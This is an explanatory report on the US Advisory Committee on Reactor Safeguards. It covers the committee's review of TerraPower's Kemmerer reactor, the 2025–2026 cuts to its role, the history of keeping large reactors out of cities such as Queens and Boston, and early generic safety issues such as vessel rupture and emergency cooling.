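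The law limits the committee to fifteen members but sets no minimum and no qualifications. Members are independent of the NRC's staff and report directly to the commissioners, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

Members work part-time, about 100 days a year according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*. Despite that title, the government pays them for up to 130 days a year. They need a security clearance and may have to sell investments or give up contracts that conflict with the work. In fiscal year 2023 the committee had 12 members, who cost an average of about $70,000 each. Its support staff, equivalent to 23 full-time employees, cost almost five times as much as all the members together. The 2023 figures come from a Columbia University study, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve,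 2026). Meserve chaired the NRC under Presidents Clinton and Bush.

The committee still has the duties Congress gave it in 1957, including reviewing every power reactor application under section 182b, and it does whatever else the Commission asks. Since 1962 it has had to review amendments to permits and licenses only when the Commission requests it. In 1977 Congress also required the committee to report annually on reactor safety research, but it dropped this requirement in 1998, according to the notes in the US Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* (2017).

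The full committee meets about ten times a year and its subcommittees about fifty times, according to *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023). In the four fiscal years that Bowen and colleagues examined, 55% of the meetings were fully open to the public and another 38% were partly open. When the committee closes part of a meeting, it is usually to protect a company's trade secrets.

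### From subcommittee to letter: Kemmerer

The committee began work on TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, well before it considered the whole application. Between June 2024 and June 2025, it wrote four letters on separate parts of the company's case, including how TerraPower would qualify its fuel and estimate the radioactive material an accident might release.

In October 2025 a subcommittee met for five days with TerraPower and the NRC's staff. The federal government had shut down, so the committee canceled its full meeting that month and set aside less urgent subjects. Shortly before the full committee met in November, the staff sent it draft chapters of the safety evaluation. NRC managers and lawyers had not finished checking the chapters, and the staff warned that the text could still change.

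The full committee met on November 5 and 6. The subcommittee's chairman presented its recommendations, and the members discussed them and agreed on a letter. They had reserved November 20 for an extra meeting but no longer needed it, according to the ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025). Chairman Walter Kirchner signed the letter on November 16, 39 days after the first October subcommittee meeting. The staff completed its final evaluation later that month and announced it on December 1.

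The members looked for features that might be "unique, novel, and/or noteworthy" rather than repeating the staff's whole review. They settled on four subjects: how the reactor controls its power, how it removes heat, how it contains radioactive material, and whether the overall argument for safety was good enough for a construction permit.

### What the committee concluded

The ACRS supported the permit in its letter, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), and no member added separate comments. The committee did not make its support conditional on any change, but it listed subjects that would need special attention when TerraPower applied for an operating license.

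Two of them closely resemble the committee's concerns about the Fermi reactor in 1956. One is the risk that the chain reaction could speed up as the core gets hotter. TerraPower expects the reaction to slow down instead, which the committee considered a strong safety feature. But this prediction depends on complicated calculations of how the fuel rods deform, and TerraPower's preliminary safety analysis report did not discuss how uncertain those calculations were. The committee wanted the company to work out the uncertainty and the margin of safety for the operating license.

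The other is a surge of power after the core melts and pieces of it fall together. Designers of earlier sodium-cooled fast reactors allowed for such an accident. TerraPower instead plans to show that it is so unlikely that the design need not allow for it. The company argues that several safety features make melting very unlikely, and that even if its metal fuel melts, it is less likely to cause a violent surge than the oxide fuel in other designs. The committee thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could prove this, but left the question for the second review.

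TerraPower has also changed the containment. Earlier reactors of this type had a containment structure with strict limits on leakage. Kemmerer will use "functional containment," a series of barriers that together must keep radiation doses within the legal limits. The barriers may leak more than those in earlier designs, and TerraPower does not classify some parts of the outer barriers as safety equipment.

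Both decisions rest on a method called the Licensing Modernization Project, which no company had used before in an application for a power reactor. The company estimates how often each accident would happen and how large a dose it would cause. The method allows larger doses from rarer accidents and sets no dose limit for those expected less than about once in two million years. The company must still check whether a slightly more severe event would have far worse results. The committee found TerraPower's preliminary report unclear about how the company would judge such rare accidents. TerraPower said it would examine any scenario with an estimated yearly chance of at least one in ten million, and any scenario, however unlikely, that could expose someone at the site boundary to more than 1,000 rem, a dose large enough to kill.

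This approach lets designers focus on the accidents that contribute most to the risk. It also makes the safety case depend heavily on the estimates. If TerraPower wrongly concluded that a severe accident was almost impossible, it might fail to prepare for the accident and might also build barriers too weak to contain it.

Other items on the committee's list were more practical:

- After a shutdown, sodium and air must carry heat away without pumps. TerraPower has to test its models of this flow and show that nothing will block the long air passages.
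- Sodium fires are hard to fight, so the committee wanted more detail on how one would spread and what would stop it.
- The equipment that passes heat from the sodium to the molten salt was "one of the least mature elements of the plant."

The committee did not ask the staff for a formal response. Its members expect to see TerraPower's answers when they review the operating license application, by which time the company will have built much of the plant.

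### Why an advisory letter carries weight

When the committee recommends a change, the staff publishes a response that explains what it will do or why it disagrees. If the staff and the committee cannot agree, the commissioners decide. The committee reported that the NRC had fully adopted, or would, about 85% of its recommendations from fiscal year 2023 and would partly adopt the rest. That rate is high, but it is self-reported, and some of the recommendations may have been easy to accept.

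The committee's advice is harder to ignore because it is public. The commissioners cannot overrule it in private, and opponents can use the committee's letter at a hearing. The Joint Committee's staff anticipated this use in 1957, arguing that published reports would give lawyers a proper basis for cross-examining witnesses. The commissioners therefore have good reason to want a disagreement settled before it reaches them.

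A company has similar reasons to change its design. In 1959, for example, the committee would not endorse a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to provide one.

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, is a more recent example. Between 2016 and 2020 the committee discussed NuScale's first design at 40 meetings and wrote 27 reports on it. In 2020 the committee concluded that the reactor could run without undue risk, but it identified several unresolved problems and asked to look at them again. One involved boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. If water containing too little boron reached the core after a shutdown, the chain reaction could restart. In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version, with design changes that dealt with the problems. The committee recommended approval in May 2025.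 Bowen and colleagues present this as a case of the committee shaping a design, although the record does not show whether NuScale or the staff would have fixed the problems without the committee.

### Does the committee duplicate the staff's work?

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argues that the committee's reviews are "lengthy," often repeat the staff's work, and impose a high burden for little safety benefit. It wants to end them for combined license applications that use a standard design the NRC has already approved.

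Writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, Emche and colleagues make a milder case. They interviewed more than 35 people, including committee members, former commissioners and former NRC staff. Interviewees overwhelmingly thought the committee could be valuable, but all agreed it needed to improve. Most wanted shorter reviews that concentrated on safety. The Alliance recommends combining subcommittee and full committee meetings that cover the same ground, and protecting staff from badgering when they cannot answer a question immediately. It also wants staff to feel free to point out when a question has little to do with safety.

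Another complaint is that the committee gets involved late. It usually writes its letter after the staff has drafted a safety evaluation, so a serious objection may reach the company after months or years of work. The earlier letters on parts of TerraPower's case reduced this problem at Kemmerer. For two later applications, at Long Mott in Texas and Clinch River in Tennessee, members discussed starting their own review without waiting for the staff.

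The committee's defenders reply that its job is different from the staff's. Staff specialists each check part of an application against the regulations, while the committee considers how the parts work together. The committee's review is most useful for a reactor like Kemmerer, because the NRC has little recent experience with sodium-cooled plants.

Bowen and colleagues also measured the delay between the staff's advanced draft and the committee's letter for new reactor approvals since 2000. An early site permit approves a location before the company applies to build there.

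| Type of approval | Number | Time from staff draft to ACRS letter | Share of total licensing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 6 | 2.4 months on average | 5.3% |
| Combined license | 8 | 2.5 months on average | 2.9% |
| Construction permit, Hermes | 1 | 3.1 months | 12.7% |
| Construction permit, Hermes 2 | 1 | 1.4 months | 9.8% |

Hermes and Hermes 2 are Kairos Power's test reactors, which have to meet less demanding standards than power reactors.

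The measure leaves out the time the staff needs to answer the committee. The committee made a recommendation on only one of the six early site permits, the one for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. It wanted a clearer explanation of the risk of explosions on passing river traffic, and the staff asked the company for more analysis. If all the time the staff then took to finish its evaluation is counted as part of the committee's review, that review took 16% to 24% of the total. But the staff took 1.2 to 5.2 months to finish the other five evaluations, where it had no recommendations to answer, so the committee probably caused only part of the 3.7 months the staff took at Grand Gulf.

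The committee spent between $5.4 million and $6.3 million in each of the four years studied, or roughly $183,000 to $245,000 per report. These averages cover both short letters on narrow technical questions and reviews that took dozens of meetings. They exclude the time companies and NRC staff take to prepare for meetings and answer questions, which may cost as much as the committee itself or more. The NRC said it could not supply figures for the staff's share.

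On this evidence, the committee is not a major cause of slow licensing, but a company might still save hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars by avoiding a review. Whether the review is worth that much depends on the reactor. Even Bowen and colleagues, who defend the committee, doubt that a review would add anything for another reactor of the same design at the Vogtle site in Georgia.

### Who should choose what the committee reviews?

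If the committee need not review every application, somebody has to choose which ones it reviews. In 1962 William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, told Congress that the committee should choose. He argued that its purpose was to check the staff's work, and that it might not be an effective check if the staff could decide when to use it. In 1974 the AEC proposed giving the choice to its commissioners. A year later the new NRC proposed giving it to the committee, whose members unanimously agreed. Congress adopted neither proposal.

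The Nuclear Innovation Alliance now wants the Commission to choose what the committee reviews. Bowen and colleagues would leave that choice to the committee, because the commissioners have less technical expertise and would probably rely on staff who might not want outsiders to examine their work. However, the commissioners are responsible for the agency's budget and schedule, and a committee that sets its own workload may have little reason to limit it.

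### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for faster licensing and broad reform of the NRC. Section 4(b) directed the agency to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" for the committee to meet its legal obligations, and to focus the committee's reviews on truly novel or noteworthy issues.

The committee began screening its work more strictly. For Long Mott, one member drafted an assessment that scored the plant's safety functions by how new they were. A separate recommendation in November 2025 was to skip reviewing a report from X-energy, the reactor's designer, on the size of the plant's emergency planning zone, because the company would use an established method. The members also agreed to replace their subcommittees in January 2026 with three broader ones, on new reactors, safety standards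 and plant operations.

The NRC also excluded the committee from some license renewals. Its regulations required the committee to review every renewal application, but in the summer of 2025 the agency exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois, citing the executive order. Bowen and colleagues object to an agency exempting itself from its own rules, although they agree that most renewals no longer need the committee's attention. The NRC had approved 89 renewals by July 2025.

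On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule that would make the changes permanent. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the rule:

- sets a minimum of seven members, compared with the nine who had served over the past year;
- ends the automatic referral of license renewals and removes the wording on referring amendments;
- ends the committee's review of NRC safety research every three years;
- removes its right to recommend a new regulation and get a response from the Commission within 90 days;
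- excludes subjects that the NRC considers unrelated or marginal to a plant's safety, including physical security and emergency planning outside the site.

The Commission can still ask for a particular review or study. The NRC estimates total savings of $16.1 million, or between about $354,000 and $390,000 a year depending on how it discounts future savings. None of these savings come from the new minimum, because the committee already has more than seven members.

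NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the rule would direct the committee's expertise to the issues where it mattered most and help the Commission decide on time. The committee's new chairman, Greg Halnon, also welcomed the rule and said it reflected the committee's mission of advising on advanced reactors (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

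The exclusion of emergency planning is harder to justify given the committee's record. In 1966 the committee warned that the AEC was paying too little attention to emergency plans, and the warning eventually led to minimum requirements for every plant. Under the new rule, if members had a similar concern and proposed a regulation, they would have no right to a response within 90 days.

Bowen and colleagues, writing seven months before the rule, worried more about political pressure. Trump had fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving cause. An administration official had also told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark to Congress but said the agency would not comply. The researchers argue that a public review by independent experts gives the NRC some protection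 from such pressure. That protection is limited because the commissioners appoint the experts.

The NRC used a direct final rule, a shortcut meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives "significant adverse comments" by December 17, 2026. Earlier in 2026, the NRC withdrew a change to the rules on aircraft crashes from another direct final rule because of objections (Federal Register, 2026).

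Section 182b requires the committee to review every new construction permit and operating license, and Congress could remove that duty but the NRC cannot do so by regulation. The House has passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, which would write the executive order's instructions on the committee into law, and the bill is now before the Senate. A 2023 draft with the same name would have limited the committee to applications that the NRC chose to send it. If Congress adopted that limit, "the minimum necessary" in the executive order could mean that the committee reviewed no new reactors.

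## Why were large reactors kept out of American cities?

AEC staff and the ACRS kept large reactors out of cities by telling companies, usually in private, that they would not support an urban site. The companies then built elsewhere. The AEC never adopted a rule against building reactors in cities, and its 1962 siting rule allowed a company to propose a site near a city if the plant had enough safety equipment to make up for the shorter distance.

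### The 1962 siting rule

In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) protected the public mainly by keeping reactors far from people. Utilities later wanted plants near their customers, and from 1957 almost every new plant had a containment building to compensate for being closer to a town. But the AEC could not work out how much closer a given safety feature should allow a reactor to be, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992). In 1959 its staff drafted criteria that relied mostly on distance, and both the industry and the ACRS objected that they were too rigid. In February 1961 the AEC published a looser version, *Reactor Site Criteria*, for comment, with a sample calculation attached. The industry objected to the calculation, so the AEC published it separately.

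The final rule, 10 CFR Part 100, came out in April 1962. A company had to assume that a serious accident had released radioactive material into the containment building, estimate how fast the building would leak, and calculate the dose to people downwind. This gave three distances:

- The exclusion area is land that the company controls, normally with no residents. A person who stood at its boundary for the first two hours of the release must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose.)
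- The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area and has few enough residents to protect in an emergency, for example by evacuating them. A person at its outer edge must not exceed the same doses while the whole radioactive cloud passes.
- The population center distance runs from the reactor to the nearest edge of a town with more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and one-third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone, and a very large city might have to be farther away.

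The AEC added the third distance because an accident worse than the assumed one was conceivable, and it might be impossible to protect a large town in time. The AEC used the dose limits only to compare sites and did not consider those doses acceptable for the public.

### Working out the distances

DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, calculated these distances for water-cooled reactors of various sizes. Engineers usually call this AEC document TID-14844. One of its examples is a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 320 megawatts of electricity. For the low population zone, the dose that matters most comes from breathing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid. Most of that dose comes from one form, iodine-131, and the calculation for it goes as follows:

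1. After a long run, the core contains about 25 million curies of iodine-131. (A curie is a measure of radioactivity.)
2. A loss-of-coolant accident melts the fuel. Half the iodine gets into the containment building, and half of that sticks to surfaces inside. About 6.3 million curies stay in the air.
3. The building leaks 0.1% of its contents per day for as long as the iodine lasts. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so most of it decays before it can leak. In total, about 72,000 curies get out.
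4. The wind blows at one meter per second and never changes direction. The weather is calm and stable, so the cloud spreads slowly.
5. A person stands in the middle of the cloud's path the whole time and breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day, or 0.000232 cubic meters per second.

The amount of iodine the person inhales is then:

inhaled amount = (breathing rate × amount leaked) ÷ (π × wind speed × σy × σz)

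Here σy and σz measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and vertically. Ten miles from the reactor, they are about 404 and 71 meters. The person therefore inhales about 0.000186 curies. Each inhaled curie of iodine-131 gives the thyroid about 1.48 million rem, so the dose is about 275 rem. Other forms of iodine bring the total to about 300 rem, which is the limit.

The low population zone therefore has to extend about ten miles. The published table gives 10.3 miles, and a population center distance of 13.7 miles. A similar calculation for the first two hours gives an exclusion area with a radius of 0.67 miles.

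Most of the assumptions were cautious. DiNunno and colleagues thought that changes in wind direction alone could reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50, and that sprays and filters inside the building could reduce it by a factor of 10 to 1,000 by removing iodine. They left both reductions out of their calculation. If the accident happened and the containment held, they expected the real doses to be many times lower than the calculated ones.

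But the result depends on the containment leaking only a thousandth of its contents per day. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that the consequences would be "many orders of magnitude" worse if the containment failed at the start.

They also meant the method to match what the AEC was already doing. They tested it on 15 existing or proposed reactors, and for 13 of them the nearest large town was farther away than the calculation required. This suggests that the method described existing practice well, but not that the practice was safe.

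Under the formula, a company could also make up for a shorter distance with safety equipment. For example, filters that removed 90% of the airborne iodine would cut the dose at every point by a factor of ten and move the edge of the low population zone in from ten miles to a little over two. The AEC invited such arguments, writing that applicants were "free—and indeed encouraged" to show that other factors mattered. The company would have to convince reviewers that the filters would work during an accident.

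### Con Edison's plan for Queens

On December 10, 1962, the Consolidated Edison Company of New York applied for a permit to build a reactor at Ravenswood, on the East River in Queens. It would be the largest nuclear plant in the world, producing about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, some of it with the help of two oil-fired heaters. The largest nuclear plant then running in the United States, Con Edison's Indian Point plant north of the city, produced 275 megawatts.

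The site was half a mile from the Queensboro Bridge and about a mile and a half from Central Park. About 28,000 people lived or worked within half a mile during the day. About five million people were within five miles by day and three million at night.

For a reactor of this power, the method in TID-14844 called for an exclusion area with a one-mile radius, a low population zone of 16.5 miles, and a distance of 21.5 miles to the nearest population center. Con Edison's proposed exclusion area measured 675 by 550 feet.

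Con Edison had practical reasons for wanting the site. Power lines in the city often had to run underground and cost about $3 million a mile. According to the New York Times' *Con Ed's vision of a nuclear future*, the company said building the same plant at Indian Point would add $75 million in transmission costs to the $175 million price. Another oil-burning plant at Ravenswood would make the air dirtier, and strikes had interrupted coal supplies.

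Con Edison argued that the containment could replace distance altogether. It proposed a concrete dome seven feet thick around two steel shells set two feet apart. Porous concrete would fill the gap between the shells, and pumps would keep the air there below atmospheric pressure. If radioactive gas leaked through the inner shell, the pumps would send it back inside. The company said that no radioactive material would escape even if the whole core melted.

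### Opposition in New York

Many people living near the site did not believe this. In February 1963, more than 250 people came through sleet and snow to a public meeting at a church in Queens. Robert Beardsly, a biology professor, told them that no dose of radiation was safe, and the borough president said he opposed the plant. Residents formed a committee against it. Most people who wrote to the AEC objected to putting a reactor in a large city, but few opposed nuclear power elsewhere.

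In April, Con Edison's chairman, Harland Forbes, told the Joint Committee that some of the objections were "rather silly" and that the public had accepted nuclear plants. The next day David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told the same committee that he would not dream of living in Queens if it had a large nuclear plant.

The City Council considered a bill to ban commercial reactors from the city. A hearing in June, at which 30 witnesses supported the ban and 29 opposed it, did not settle the matter. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent a statement suggesting that the city had no power to pass such a law because Congress had given the decision to the federal government.

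Seaborg also defended nuclear power in a November speech, saying he would be willing to live near a modern plant. Lilienthal accused him of prejudging the application. By then, though, the AEC's own staff had serious doubts about Ravenswood.

### What the AEC's reviewers thought

The staff decided to study the containment first, because there was no point in reviewing the rest of the plant if the containment was not good enough. In August 1963 they asked Con Edison how it would measure leaks, monitor the places where pipes and cables passed through the walls, and filter the air inside.

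They also ran a computer study of possible accidents, which showed that the plant would exceed the dose limits in the siting rule even if all its safety equipment worked as planned. In a draft report to the ACRS, the staff called the proposal unacceptable and wrote that the problem of proving that almost nothing would escape "appears overwhelming."

The ACRS members assigned to the case began with an open mind, but they too came to doubt the plan. Their chairman called the site "lousy." When another member suggested a different site, Con Edison replied that transmission would cost too much. The members agreed among themselves that radioactive material might bypass the double containment in many ways, and that even a very small release might be intolerable at this site. In November one member said that if the committee was going to reject the plant, it should tell the company soon to save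 time and money.

### Why Con Edison withdrew

Con Edison withdrew the application on January 3, 1964, before the staff had issued a final evaluation or the commissioners had voted, so the AEC made no legal decision on it.

Con Edison said that it had found cheaper power in Canada, where it could buy hydroelectricity for 5 to 6 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.5 to 7 mills from Ravenswood. In 1963 it had said that it would postpone all new plants if it got such a deal. However, an ACRS member noticed a contradiction, because the Canadian price covered delivery only to the edge of the company's service area, and the company had justified Ravenswood by pointing to the cost of bringing power into the city.

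Con Edison denied that public opposition had influenced it. Walker concludes that the reviewers' doubts played a major, perhaps decisive, part in the decision. This is plausible because the company apparently knew about the staff's conclusion by November, when it offered to study additional safeguards. But the Canadian power was a real alternative, so the record does not show what Con Edison would have done without that option.

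### Is a reactor safe enough for the country safe enough for the city?

Forbes thought the AEC's position made no sense. He said a plant was either safe to build or it wasn't, whether an accident would affect 500 people or 5 million. Lochbaum (2014), in *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, called this a difficult question for the AEC, which was approving similar reactors elsewhere. A Westinghouse manager said in 1966 that safety was just as important at a remote plant as in a city.

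In a 1965 paper on urban sites, the AEC's staff gave two reasons for keeping large reactors out of cities. They had little experience with the newest containments and other safeguards, and did not know how reliable these would be. They also worried about smaller accidents, which seemed more likely than major ones. In the countryside, a small release could thin out before it reached many people, whereas they assumed that a major accident would probably do no more harm in a city than 20 or 30 miles outside it. Walker adds that it is much easier to evacuate hundreds or thousands of people than millions.

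Forbes would have had a strong case if anyone could have shown that the safeguards were almost certain to work. Nobody could, and distance limits the harm even when the safety analysis is wrong, because it doesn't depend on a pump starting or a valve closing. But distance doesn't make an accident less likely, and it doesn't help someone who lives next to a rural plant. It is therefore a poor replacement for good engineering, though a useful addition to it. It also has no real equivalent for an AI model, which can run anywhere.

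### How an unwritten rule took hold

In January 1965 the Boston Edison Company told the AEC that it wanted to build a 600-megawatt reactor at its Edgar site, about nine miles from the center of Boston. A million people lived within ten miles. Harold Price, who headed the AEC's regulatory staff, asked the commissioners for a public policy against large reactors in big cities. He wanted companies to know the policy before they spent money on an application, and he remembered that the Ravenswood dispute had lasted more than a year.

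Almost everyone else at the AEC opposed him. The ACRS wanted to stay flexible, though it advised that any reactor in a city should closely resemble ones that had already run well. The AEC's reactor development division feared that a ban would make the public think reactors were unsafe. The timing was also awkward because Congress was about to consider renewing the Price-Anderson accident insurance. If the AEC said reactors were safe enough for cities, the insurance would seem hardly necessary, but a ban would suggest that reactors were unsafe. The commissioners took no action.

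The ACRS also sent its views to the commissioners as a working paper rather than its usual public report, hoping to keep the question inside the agency for the time being. The 1957 publication requirement covered its reports on individual applications, not informal advice on general policy.

Boston Edison continued planning for another year. In January 1966 Richard Doan, the head of reactor licensing, told the company he thought the staff would not approve the site until the industry had more experience with the safeguards. He said nobody at the agency wanted to say officially that large reactors in cities were unacceptable. The company moved the project to a site near Plymouth, Massachusetts. Its president had reported no public opposition around Boston, so this case shows more clearly than Ravenswood that the reviewers' doubts alone could make a company move a plant.

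Two months later Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, said at a conference that the AEC was unlikely to allow a large reactor in a city in the near future. This was the AEC's clearest public statement so far, but it was not a rule.

In late 1965 Con Edison announced a second reactor at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. The ACRS was starting to doubt that a containment would survive a core meltdown, and the plant's designers added more emergency cooling and other equipment. The AEC granted the permit, but its staff privately agreed to oppose any large reactor at a site with more people nearby than Indian Point.

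They soon applied this limit to a plant that Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey utility, wanted to build at Burlington, 17 miles from Philadelphia. The ACRS unanimously considered the site unsuitable. At Price's suggestion, it told the company only that it did not see how it could endorse the proposal, which let the company avoid a formal rejection by changing the site. In January 1968 the company announced that it would build in a thinly populated township.

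Commonwealth Edison proposed two reactors at Zion, Illinois, about halfway between Chicago and Milwaukee, on a site much like Indian Point. The staff accepted the site but required charcoal filters to catch iodine, and Zion became a second benchmark.

| Proposed plant | Electric power (megawatts) | People nearby | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravenswood | 1,000 | 3 million within 5 miles at night | Company withdrew |
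| Edgar, near Boston | 600 | 250,000 within 5 miles; 1 million within 10 | Company chose another site |
| Indian Point 2 | 873 | 38,730 within 4 miles; 155,510 within 10 | Permit granted |
| Burlington | 993 | More densely populated than Indian Point | Company chose another site |
| Zion 1 and 2 | 1,040 each | 38,855 within 4 miles; 200,000 within 10 | Staff accepted the site |

The limit was a practical compromise and did not come from the calculations in Part 100. The staff refused to approve any site more crowded than the most crowded one they had been willing to accept.

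### Discouraging an application instead of refusing it

This informal approach had some advantages. A company could learn of the staff's doubts before spending much on a site, and could choose another site without the embarrassment of a formal rejection. The AEC also remained free to change its mind as it learned more about the safeguards.

The main disadvantage was that nobody had to give a public decision with reasons. At Ravenswood, the staff had good reason to refuse a permit, since its own study showed that the plant would exceed the dose limits. If the AEC had formally refused, other companies would have learned what was wrong with the plan, Con Edison would have had a decision to challenge, and the people of Queens would have known whether the AEC agreed with them. Instead, companies kept proposing urban sites and had to find out for themselves whether the AEC would accept them. Con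 Edison suggested an underground reactor on an island in the East River in 1968, and reactors on artificial islands off Coney Island and Staten Island in 1970. Walker told the New York Times that neither plan ever had a chance of approval.

The commissioners are mostly responsible for this. Price had asked them for a clear policy, but they preferred not to adopt one, largely because it might discourage the growth of nuclear power.

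### Later attempts to write the rule down

Taylor, then the NRC's top staff official, admitted in *Options with Regard to Revising 10 CFR Part 100, Reactor Site Criteria* (1994) that Part 100 had given no effective guidance on sites near major cities. The staff first gave numerical values for population density in 1975, in a guide that was not part of the regulation.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force that studied the question after 1978 found that letting companies make up for poor sites with better equipment had improved reactor designs but had also made distance seem less important. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission recommended putting new plants far from cities wherever feasible, and in 1980 Congress told the NRC to write population limits into its rules. According to the NRC's *Task II.A Siting*, the staff stopped this work in mid-1981 because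 the agency was developing broader safety goals.

In 1992 the NRC proposed a rule with fixed population densities and an exclusion area extending at least 0.4 miles from the reactor. The industry, environmental groups and other countries objected that it was too rigid. Taylor recommended withdrawing it in 1994. He suggested requiring only that reactors be "away from" densely populated centers, and putting the numbers in guidance. He acknowledged that this would at first lead to more arguments at hearings about what the words meant.

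## What happened to safety problems shared by many reactors?

The AEC and the NRC usually kept licensing reactors while they studied problems that many plants shared. The ACRS reviewed one application at a time, but from the mid-1960s the same unanswered questions kept coming up because companies were ordering similar water-cooled reactors. These questions came to be called generic safety issues, and the agencies worked on them separately from individual applications. Some took more than a decade to settle.

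### Could the reactor vessel burst?

A reactor's pressure vessel is the steel container, three to ten inches thick, that holds the core and cooling water. If it split open, the water would escape, and the break might also disable the emergency equipment. Designers thought a large, sudden rupture was so unlikely that they did not plan for one.

In 1965 Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second reactor at Dresden, Illinois, about 40 miles from Chicago. At 715 megawatts, it would be considerably larger than any plant the AEC had licensed. David Okrent, a physicist on the ACRS, asked what would happen if the reactor vessel failed. Walker writes that a representative of General Electric, the builder, answered that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

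The members disagreed about whether a complete break was possible. They endorsed the permit because the site was far from large towns, and they wrote separately to the AEC's chairman about vessels in general. That letter is dated November 24, the same date that the NRC's *ACRS 1965 Letter Reports* gives for the committee's report on Dresden.

In the general letter, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), the committee called the probability of a major failure "very low" and saw no undue hazard to the public. But it expected reactors to become larger, more numerous and closer to cities, so it recommended better stress analysis and inspection to make vessels less likely to fail. It also recommended limiting the harm if one did fail, for example with a containment that flying metal could not pierce and emergency cooling that would still work after the vessel had moved or broken.

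Manufacturers were annoyed. "If so where is it going to stop?" one industry representative asked. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made vessels, believed the possibility of a massive failure was already zero.

The first recommendation led to changes in the industry's code for vessels. In August 1967 the AEC proposed detailed criteria for making and inspecting them. Industry experts complained that some were impossible to meet with existing technology, but the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which wrote the code, eventually adopted a number of the criteria. In 1974, according to the NRC, the ACRS put the chance of a disruptive failure at less than one in a million per year for each vessel built and inspected to that code.

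The second recommendation made little progress. The committee wanted extra protection mainly for reactors near cities, but the AEC's staff thought that any feature required there would have to be required everywhere. In 1968 the committee wrote in a draft letter that sites in more populated areas still needed substantial additional measures, but it never sent the letter.

### Core meltdown and the Ergen task force

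In 1966, while reviewing a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point, ACRS members asked what would happen if the core lost its water and the emergency cooling also failed. Larger reactors produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might melt through the reactor vessel and the concrete floor, or set off a steam explosion.

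Neither manufacturer could show how to stop this. General Electric added another emergency cooling system at Dresden. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the Indian Point vessel, but Westinghouse too relied mainly on preventing a meltdown.

The committee again endorsed both plants and drafted a general letter. It wanted the AEC to develop more reliable emergency cooling, along with designs that could survive a meltdown if the cooling failed. It hoped both would be highly developed within two years. On September 8 the commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back. They feared the public would misunderstand it, and Chairman Glenn Seaborg thought it could hurt the industry. He offered to set up a task force instead.

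Some members objected that they had tied their support for the two permits to sending the letter. The committee still agreed to withhold it, but in October it sent a milder letter that put meltdowns and emergency cooling at the top of a list of research needs. A general warning could legally stay private, as could the committee's informal advice on urban sites.

William Ergen, a former ACRS member from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the task force. Six of the other eleven members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and institutes. The AEC wanted a report in about two months but did not publish one until October 1967, a year after the group began.

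The task force concluded that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain the containment would hold. It also concluded that existing cooling systems were good enough to prevent a meltdown. Ergen and a minority of members thought that many of the conclusions "represent judgments rather than solid fact." They considered a dissent but settled for changes to the text. The task force recommended only a small effort on designs that could survive a meltdown, which disappointed the ACRS. The AEC's press release mentioned none of the findings.

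Reviewers had counted on the containment to protect the public even if everything inside it failed, but the report undermined that assumption. It now seemed that a failure of emergency cooling could destroy both the core and the containment, and nobody had tested emergency cooling in a real reactor accident.

### How well did emergency cooling work?

The AEC planned to run that test at LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho where researchers would deliberately cause a loss-of-coolant accident. In 1963 it hoped to have LOFT ready by 1965. After the change of emphasis in 1967, engineers had to redesign the equipment to test emergency cooling, which nearly stopped construction for two years. Poor management by the contractor, strict quality standards and tight budgets caused more delay. The AEC was also moving safety money to its favorite project, the breeder reactor. By early 1970 it did not expect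 the main tests until late 1974.

The first bad results came from a much smaller experiment. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho electrically heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break, and turned on the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break.

The model was a poor copy of a power plant. A real core was 144 inches long, and a real plant had two to four cooling loops instead of the model's one, which gave the water more ways to reach the core. But the result had surprised the researchers, so it cast doubt on the computer programs companies used to predict how their own systems would perform.

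Tests at Oak Ridge raised a separate problem. Manufacturers said the fuel's cladding would hold together below 2,700°F, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that it could become brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. If it shattered, the core could collapse into a heap that water could not cool. The cladding could also swell more than the manufacturers had found, which might block the flow of water.

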